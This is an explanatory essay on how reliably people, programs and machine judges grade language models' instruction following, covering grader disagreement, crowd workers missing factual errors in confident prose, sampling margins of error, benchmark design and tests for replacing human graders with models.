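A change of evidence can alter the reason without altering the label. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had the same five people judge 225 statements twice, first against a written caption and later against the photograph it described. In 170 cases, the pattern of disagreement changed between the two versions. Riedler and colleagues compared the 850 pairs of explanations for those cases:

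| What changed between caption and photograph | Pairs of explanations |
|---|---|
| Label and reason | 414 |
| Nothing | 234 |
| Reason only | 157 |
| Label only, or unclear | 45 |

Among the pairs with an unchanged label and a clear reason, the reason changed in 40% (157 of 391). That share is probably too high, since the count leaves out the 55 cases in which the pattern of disagreement stayed the same or everyone switched label together. Graders also had good cause to give new reasons, because they were looking at new evidence. Still, if a revised response gets the same score when regraded, the original fault may have been replaced by another.

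The photographs didn't reduce disagreement overall, which fell for 63 statements and rose for 85. People were also fairly confident when they disagreed. Their average confidence was 4.67 out of 6 for captions that split them three to two, compared with 5.39 when they were unanimous.

Some differences between explanations come from the person rather than the item. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could identify which of VariErr's four labellers had written an explanation. The program was right about 57% of the time when given one label and explanation with the influence of the item's content reduced, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 96% of the time when given the average of 50 labels and explanations from the same person. One labeller tended to write the longest explanations, and another used the most first-person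 statements and words such as "could" and "might".

If graders of responses have equally stable habits, a complaint about length is weaker evidence about the response when it comes from someone who always mentions length than from someone who rarely does. The rules of HelpSteer3-Preference would hide some of these habits, because they fix how an explanation opens and forbid first-person statements. Identifying which of its thousands of graders wrote an explanation would also be much harder than identifying one of four. A stable habit can also be wrong, as when a grader always overlooks capital letters.

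### When "relevant" means different things

Graders can read the same word in a rubric differently. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds test questions for a stated purpose, such as learning differential equations. Ten language-technology practitioners judged whether the questions it found were relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant, with three of them judging each question and 4,260 judgements in total. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.10 to 0.29, though the lowest figure comes from a set in which nearly everything was relevant, which lowers kappa.

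For differential equations, the tool found a question in Spanish that asks for an antiderivative. One person considered it relevant because solving differential equations requires antiderivatives. Another objected that the question tests translation and general mathematics rather than differential equations. For detecting emotional support in conversations, the tool found a question about whether a message is negative, neutral or positive. One person called this relevant to detecting emotions, and another replied, in effect, that recognizing an emotion isn't the same as recognizing support.

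Diddee and colleagues found that most disagreements were between "relevant" and "partially relevant", and they attribute these mainly to differences in strictness, which fits the overall counts. In these two examples, however, people disagree about what relevance requires. One accepts a question that tests a necessary skill, and the other wants the question to test the stated purpose itself. A sentence in the rubric saying which is required could resolve this, but a stricter or looser threshold wouldn't. The same would apply to a grader deciding whether every paragraph of an essay is "relevant to the topic".

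### Error or information

Researchers have long treated disagreement as error to remove. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, trace a shift from this view towards treating it as information about how people interpret a text. The two views lead to different models. The older one assumes that each item $i$ has a single true label $z$, which nobody observes directly, and that graders report it with varying reliability:

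$$P(y_{i1},\dots,y_{in}) = \sum_{z} P(z)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(y_{ij}\mid z,a_j)$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is grader $j$'s label and $a_j$ describes how that grader tends to err. If a grader often says yes when the truth is no, the model learns to discount that grader's yes. Many newer models drop $z$ and predict each grader's label from the item $x_i$ and the grader:

$$P(y_{ij}\mid x_i,a_j)$$

The two approaches disagree about whether a true label $z$ exists. One clearly exists for "use lower-case markers", but for "make it funny" it is hard to say what the true label would be, apart from how many people laugh.

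Some disagreement is certainly error. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If those inconsistencies are independent, two people with identical views would also disagree about a quarter of the time. Any collection of disagreements will include a good number of these errors, and it would be a mistake to preserve them as differences in perspective.

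But random slips can't explain all the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both graders' average preference and how much they would disagree. Given one pair of responses that strongly divided graders and one on which they agreed, the best model identified the divisive pair about 62% of the time for MultiPref and 65% for HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. So something in the prompts and responses makes disagreement more likely. Graders' values may clash, but graders probably also make more mistakes on difficult responses.

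Removing disagreement can also train a system to favor one response confidently when people are divided. In the same study, a machine judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73% of pairs on which graders agreed. Zhang and colleagues also found six cases in another benchmark where the prompt was underspecified and one model asked the user to clarify. The machine judge marked that response as the loser in five. For the encryption prompt, the most useful response might have been to ask which first letter the user meant.

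Wang and colleagues take the first view in HelpSteer3-Preference, at least for training data. They drop high-disagreement pairs because the task may have been "overly subjective" or graders may have missed something important. Correcting an oversight would make the pair usable, but if the task was subjective, the disagreement may be the most accurate description of the pair. Filtering removes both kinds, so the public preferences can't show how common each one is.

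*GrowLoop* (2026) takes the second view. A panel of experts rated conversational responses and was unanimous on only about half of them. The experts differed over style, what the user was feeling or wanted, and whether to offer advice. The paper therefore requires a machine judge to match the experts where they agree, but elsewhere only to stay within the range of their opinions. This works well for tone, but for constraints with a checkable answer, it would treat a grader's mistake as an acceptable opinion. If B were on the panel, for example, a machine judge could report that Program 1 doesn't reverse the words and still be within range.

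The view that disagreement is error fits counts, letter case, required sections, forbidden words and most factual claims. A grader who got one of these wrong should change the verdict when shown the relevant line, and the project can delete the original verdict without losing anything. This view also fits a vague constraint such as "around 150 words" once the guidelines set a margin, because a grader who then fails a response within that margin has made a mistake.

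The information view fits constraints that depend on a reader's reaction, such as humour, tone and literary style. It also fits judgements about which broken constraint matters more when the guidelines don't rank them. Even here, graders can be wrong about facts. They can reasonably disagree about whether the Jabberwocky recipe is funny, but a grader who says it contains no beans has misread it.

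Disagreements over ambiguous prompts are the hardest to classify, because the correct verdict depends on how the prompt is read, and the prompt supports more than one reading. In another of NVIDIA's examples, a user who has been learning the database language SQL asks for an explanation of airlines' "product purchase patterns" with an example. The response consists mostly of SQL queries. Two graders called it partially helpful because it didn't explain how customers buy tickets, while a third judged mainly the SQL and called it mostly helpful. A separate writer then revised the response using all three comments, and the new version explains the patterns and gives a query for each.

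An averaged rating would have been much less useful to that writer. The equivalent for Program 1 would be to discard B's false claims and keep two verdicts on the inserted letter, which is correct if "first letter" refers to the reversed word and incorrect if it refers to the original.

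## What the scores show about a model, and what they do not

Agreement between graders measures reliability, which means that different graders reach the same result. Validity means that a score measures what it is supposed to, in this case how well a model follows instructions. A score that is mostly noise can't be valid, but a very reliable score can still be wrong. For example, three graders who all believed that respiration releases oxygen would agree perfectly on the same wrong verdict for Response 2 of the oxygen list.

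Making a constraint easier to agree on can reduce validity. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, study how people and language models label political texts. They point out that researchers can make labelling trivially repeatable by counting a keyword, but that this usually measures the concept badly. Similarly, if a project replaced "use a formal tone" with "use no contractions", graders would rarely disagree, but a rude letter without contractions would pass.

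### Errors that graders share

Graders are likely to make the same mistake when a failure takes effort to find, such as a false date in an otherwise good summary, because everyone who skips the check answers "yes". Confident writing may make people less inclined to check.

In the first of two experiments in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers marked whether each of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides contained each of ten types of error. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source had much less effect, so a text could easily contain them and still get a good overall rating.

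The workers also saw some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. They rated these below the other response more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched responses, although neither depends on the prompt. A bad first impression seems to have affected their answers to unrelated questions, so a grader's general opinion of a response can still influence a verdict even with a checklist.

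For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves as a reference. These are the shares of responses with an error, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Format or length errors: crowd | Format or length errors: researchers |
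|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Even if every factual error the crowd workers reported was real, they found only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary responses and a tenth of those in assertive ones. They had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. More workers of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped much, because the figures already combine several people's answers.

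The last two columns are more relevant to constraints because they cover format and length requirements in the prompt. In both, the workers reported more errors than the researchers found, and assertiveness had no significant effect. Confident prose is therefore mainly a risk when graders judge facts or faithfulness to a source, and is less likely to make them miss a formatting error such as a misplaced capital letter.

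The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers acted as their own experts and concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Judging by the percentages, they checked only about 50 to 60 responses in each style, so 12.5% and 24.6% would be 6 and 14 responses. The gap between the crowd and the researchers on ordinary responses is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison between styles is less certain.

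Agreement figures would not have revealed the problem, because Gwet's AC1 is also high when nearly all graders miss the same error. In the first experiment, AC1 was 0.64 for factual errors, which Hosking and colleagues call good.

Later work supports the warning but suggests that it applies especially to crowd workers. Nakamura and colleagues had 165 crowd workers and three PhD students label the same political texts, and the crowd agreed with the students much less than the students agreed with one another. In Wen and colleagues' IF-RewardBench, a separate team of graders working from checklists of constraints found at least 59% of the broken constraints, the lowest figure consistent with the paper's combined score. That is well above a fifth, although a broken constraint is often easier to find than a false claim. A confident tone also misled Tripathi and colleagues' machine judges when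 they compared two responses. None of these studies repeats Hosking and colleagues' experiment with trained graders and current models, which write much more convincingly than those of 2023.

### How much a score could change by chance

Even if every verdict is correct, the score comes from a limited number of prompts. Suppose a model satisfies every constraint on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen prompts. The usual 95% margin of error is

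$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model's rate is 60% on 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so its rate on all prompts of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The margin is about 5 points with 400 prompts and about 3 with 1,000.

Adding constraints to each prompt doesn't help as much as adding prompts. Suppose the 100 prompts have five constraints each, and the model satisfies 85% of the 500. If the verdicts were independent, the margin would be 3.1 points. But a model that misunderstands a prompt may break several of its constraints at once. If verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$ and each prompt has $m$ constraints, the variance is larger by a factor of

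$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2 and the margin grows to 4.6 points. The 500 verdicts then carry as much information as about 227 independent ones. A researcher can avoid estimating the correlation by calculating each prompt's satisfaction rate and finding the margin from the spread of those 100 rates.

Meeting one constraint can also make another harder to meet. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* introduces MOSAIC, a benchmark of 4,000 prompts with up to 20 constraints each, and reports how often models satisfied pairs of constraints together. Nearly all the models had trouble combining required keywords with an easy reading level, and the correlation between the two was −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B. The strongest positive correlation the study discusses is 0.87, between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language for DeepSeek-R1 8B. That figure depends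 on only a handful of cases, because the model failed each of these constraints in less than 0.2% of responses.

Two models should answer the same prompts, because some prompts are harder than others. In this example, Model A satisfies every constraint on 60 of 100 prompts and Model B on 50:

| | Model B satisfies all | Model B breaks at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Model A satisfies all | 45 | 15 |
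| Model A breaks at least one | 5 | 35 |

If the models had answered separate sets of 100 prompts, the difference would be 10 points with a margin of about 14, and Model B could easily be the better one. On the same prompts, only the 20 on which they differ matter. With $b$ prompts that only Model A gets right and $c$ that only Model B gets right, the margin for the difference is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

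or 8.5 points here, so Model A is probably better. The same formula shows that o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o on CFBench, 12 of 500 prompts, was most likely within the range of chance. To rule chance out at the usual level, the two models could have differed on no more than about 37 prompts, which is hard to believe when each passed fewer than half of them.

None of these margins accounts for grader mistakes. If graders systematically overlook false claims, or wrongly fail perfect responses to long lists of constraints, testing more prompts narrows the margins without correcting the scores.

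### From the test prompts to other prompts

The margin of error is also valid only if the prompts are a random sample of the ones that matter, and benchmark prompts almost never are. Wen and colleagues narrowed about 24,600 instructions to 842. They removed prompts that had ambiguous or inconsistent constraints or demanded highly specialised knowledge, and they balanced the number and type of constraints. These steps are sensible if people have to grade the responses, but they mean the scores don't measure how a model handles vague or specialised requests, which are common in real use.

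MOSAIC's prompts are more artificial. A program combines one of four writing tasks, such as a marketing email, with one of eight products and between 1 and 20 constraints from a list of 21. This gives more control, because every constraint appears in different positions and in lists of different lengths. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, for instance, were better at following constraints near the start of the list, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better on later ones. But few people would ask for a product review with 20 random constraints. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* acknowledges that such prompts may lack the ambiguity and unstated context of real ones.

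The mix of constraints can decide which model looks better. These are the shares of responses that satisfied two of MOSAIC's constraints, according to its checking programs:

| Model | Lists using only dashes | No banned keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 7% | 91% |

A benchmark with many lists would favour Llama, and one with many banned words would favour Claude and Gemini. A model's average score over both kinds of prompt would depend mostly on how many of each the designers included. Grading responses to 200 of a company's own prompts is a better way to predict how well a model will serve that company than relying on a large general benchmark.

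Researchers learn little from constraints that nearly every response satisfies. For all seven models in the study, at least 99% of responses avoided contradictions and at least 99% had a clear purpose. These results can't distinguish one model from another. They also don't show that the instruction had any effect, because a model would probably avoid contradicting itself anyway. The simplest check is to send the same prompts without the constraint. If 90% of a model's lists have lower-case markers when nobody asks for them, a rate of 95% with the instruction is weak evidence of instruction following, even if every verdict is correct.

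As models improve, grading mistakes also make up a larger share of the recorded failures. Suppose a model satisfies 990 of 1,000 constraints and graders get 3% of verdicts wrong. They will catch nearly all of the 10 real failures but also record about 30 false ones, so about three-quarters of the recorded failures are false. A researcher who wants to know what such a model gets wrong should have a second person check every "no" verdict.

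Results can also depend on the graders. Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared more than 100 crowd raters with safety experts on 350 conversations between people and chatbots. They argue that conclusions about safety may depend on who defines it and who judges it. The choice of graders matters much less for a word count than for a constraint such as "suitable for children", which teachers and computer science students could easily judge differently.

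Scores also tell readers less when responses are long and specialised. A grader can confirm that a letter to a film's bond company has all the required sections without knowing whether its account of the insurance terms is right. If the guidelines offer no "cannot tell" option, the grader may well answer "yes" because the letter looks professional. Other graders who lack the same knowledge would probably do the same. For such responses, a project needs specialists with enough time to check claims, or it should limit its conclusions to the constraints its graders could judge.

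### Programs and machine judges

A program scores the same response the same way every time, but whether the score is valid depends on the rule someone wrote. MOSAIC's programs score how fully each response meets a constraint, from 0 to 1, and count 0.5 or higher as satisfied. A response that meets a constraint only halfway therefore always passes, although it would fail under Qin and colleagues' rule. DeepSeek's 7% result for lists might also be partly due to the symbols it used. If it used asterisks instead of dashes, it broke the constraint, but most users would mind that less than a missing list.

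*Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, from January 2026, used GPT-4o-mini to judge constraints that its programs couldn't check. Two experts also judged 250 of the responses. Their agreement was 0.94 with each other, and 0.82 and 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini. The paper calls this "a high degree of reliability" but doesn't name the agreement measure. If the figures are simple percentages, each expert disagreed with GPT-4o-mini about three times as often as with the other expert.

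In most of these disagreements, the machine judge was probably more lenient than the expert. Across the whole benchmark, it answered "no" on only about 6% of constraints. If the 250 responses were similar and the figures are percentages, at most about 6 of the 17 or 18 points of disagreement can come from the machine being stricter. The rest must come from responses that the machine passed and an expert failed. The near-perfect results for qualities such as a clear purpose may therefore be too high.

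Lee and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing machine judges with their human labels for 653 constraints. They measured the share of verdicts that were right and macro-F1. The F1 score for a label combines the share of real cases that a judge finds with the share of its reported cases that are real. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for yes, partial and no, so the rare labels count as much as the common one. The first row of the table shows the scores of a hypothetical judge that answers "yes" to everything.

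| Judge | Verdicts right | Macro-F1 | Verdicts that varied over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 0.53 | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9% | 0.62 | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 | 35.4% |

Answering "yes" every time without reading would get more verdicts right than most of these models do. Macro-F1 is a more sensible measure because it gives each label equal weight. All the judges whose results Lee and colleagues broke down by label were good at recognizing satisfied constraints, worse at recognizing broken ones, and worst by far at recognizing partly satisfied ones. They labelled partly satisfied constraints "yes" more often than "partial". Some of these errors may be mistakes by the human graders, because people find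 "partial" difficult too.

The last column measures reliability, which doesn't follow the other two columns. Machine judges, like people, can be consistently wrong. Reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-5.2's macro-F1 slightly, but it also increased the share of its verdicts that varied, which was 9.5% without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most consistent judge, with only 2.9% of its verdicts varying, although its macro-F1 of 0.59 was below Sonnet's.

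IF-RewardBench (March 2026) also has a human baseline. Wen and colleagues collected 6,011 responses from 16 models and had people label whether each response followed each constraint. They then tested 22 machine judges and a separate human team against these labels. The last column shows how well the resulting scores rank several responses to the same prompt, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Judge | F1 on satisfied constraints | F1 on broken constraints | Ranking |
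|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The judges differ little on satisfied constraints but a great deal on broken ones. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human team followed the same procedure that produced the reference labels, with two graders and an inspector, while each machine judge normally answered once. Asking GLM-4.6 five times and taking the majority answer raised its ranking score from 0.42 to 0.48. The machine judges in the table are also no longer the newest models, so the gap with people may have narrowed or closed.

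Two other results from IF-RewardBench are likely to hold for longer. Machine judges did better on numbers and format than on style and on constraints that set a situation, where they fell furthest behind people. They also did worse when a stronger model had written the responses. A machine judge validated on a small model's obvious failures may therefore be less reliable on the subtler failures of the model a company wants to test.

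How reliable a judge appears depends on the test, just as a graded model's score does. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models as judges on four sets of paired responses with human labels. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 83% of the time on LLMBar-Natural but only 36% of the time on LLMBar-Adversarial, which is worse than guessing. LLMBar tests whether an appealing style distracts judges from how well a response follows the instructions.

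It makes sense to use programs to check counts and exact words, and people to judge anything that needs expertise or a reader's reaction. Machine judges can cover much of what remains if a project first measures how many broken constraints they find.

### When a machine may replace a grader

People also disagree with one another, so a machine judge shouldn't have to match them perfectly. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether a machine is an acceptable substitute for one more human grader. The test needs at least three graders and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all judged.

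1. Leave out one grader.
2. For each item, measure how well the machine's verdict matches the remaining graders' verdicts, and how well the omitted grader's verdict matches them.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the machine does at least as well as the omitted grader ($\rho^f$), and the share on which the grader does at least as well as the machine ($\rho^h$). Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the machine's lower cost.
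5. Repeat this for every grader, with a correction for running several tests. The machine passes overall if it passes against at least half of them.

Suppose graders A and B and the machine all mark a response as satisfying a constraint, and grader C marks it as not satisfying it. When C is left out, the machine matches both remaining graders and C matches neither, so the machine wins. When A is left out, the machine and A both match B but not C, so they tie.

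Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.2 for experts, who cost more. The allowance can decide whether the machine passes. If the machine beats an expert on 10 of 100 items, loses on 15 and ties on 75, then $\rho^f$ is 0.85 and $\rho^h$ is 0.90. The machine did slightly worse than this expert, but it passes comfortably with an allowance of 0.2 and fails with 0.1. A pass therefore means that the machine is good enough for the price, not necessarily that it is as good as the expert.

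The basic test is also too easy to pass when most constraints are satisfied. If three experts agree on all of 300 verdicts, and 15% of those verdicts are "no", a machine that always answers "yes" ties with each expert on 85% of the verdicts and loses on the rest. The difference of 0.15 is significantly smaller than the allowance of 0.2, so the machine passes without detecting a single broken constraint. Calderon and colleagues describe a modified version for unbalanced labels, and projects that grade constraints should use it or test the broken constraints separately.

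On nine of the ten datasets in Calderon and colleagues' experiments, at least one of the six models passed with at least one way of writing the prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where graders compare two conversations with language models. The other tasks range from labelling restaurant reviews to examining photographs of skin lesions, and none involves prompts with several constraints. Even within the skin-lesion task, the models passed when judging colours but struggled with shapes. Passing on one type of constraint therefore does not justify using a model to grade another.

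The most basic limitation is that the test compares the machine with the same graders whose verdicts serve as the standard. Calderon and colleagues assume that nobody has the true labels, so a machine scores well by agreeing with the other graders. They prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, a machine that always reproduces the majority gets the best possible score. If all three graders overlook the mistake about respiration in the oxygen list, a machine that catches it loses to each of them, while one that also misses it is not penalized.

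Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose weak graders to make a machine look good, and they recommend publishing the graders' agreement. Publishing agreement exposes inconsistent graders, but those who are consistently fooled by the same confident prose go undetected.

Nakamura and colleagues reject the assumption that the human label is right whenever people and machines differ. The three researchers and 13 language models applied the same instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha. Twelve of the models agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. The models also had trouble with the same texts as the researchers. When two researchers agreed on a text, the models matched the third about 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the two disagreed. Rewriting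 the instructions for one task raised agreement between the researchers from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

This is good evidence that unclear instructions cause many apparent machine errors. It doesn't show that the shared labels are right, since people and models that learned from human writing could easily share a misunderstanding. Checking the labels requires some answers that don't depend on the graders' opinions. A project could take responses that satisfy every constraint, edit each one to break a single constraint, and measure how often people and machines detect the violation. Having them score a cautious and a confident version of each response would also measure the effect that Hosking and colleagues found. For factual constraints, a specialist with plenty of time and access to sources can settle a sample of the verdicts, including some that everyone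 agreed on.

### What the ratings can support

These scores describe text a model produced under particular conditions. They don't show why the model produced it. A response may have lower-case list markers because the model acted on the instruction or because it usually writes lists that way. Comparing responses with and without the instruction can show that the instruction changed the output, but it doesn't establish whether the model intends to comply. A model that follows formatting rules in a test could also behave differently in a long conversation, with access to other software, or when an instruction conflicts with something else it has learned to do, and only tests in those settings would show whether it does.

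| Claim the ratings can support | Evidence it needs | Claim they cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| This response broke the lower-case rule | The prompt, the response and a verdict that identifies the markers | The model doesn't know what lower case is |
| The graders apply the rules consistently | Independent verdicts on the same constraints, including enough broken ones | The verdicts are correct |
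| The graders rarely miss this kind of failure | Responses with known failures, some of them in confident prose | The graders would also notice failures outside their expertise |
| The model satisfies every constraint on about 60% of prompts like these | A random sample of such prompts, a margin of error calculated by prompt, and an estimate of grading mistakes | The model will comply at the same rate in other settings |
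| The instruction changes what the model writes | The same prompts with and without the constraint | The model intends to comply |
| Model A satisfies these constraints more often than Model B | The same prompts and grading rules for both, with graders who don't know which model wrote which response | Model A is better at following instructions in general |
| A machine judge can grade more responses of this kind | Separate results for satisfied, partly satisfied and broken constraints, checked against answers that don't rely only on the graders | The judge is equally reliable on new types of constraint or on stronger models |
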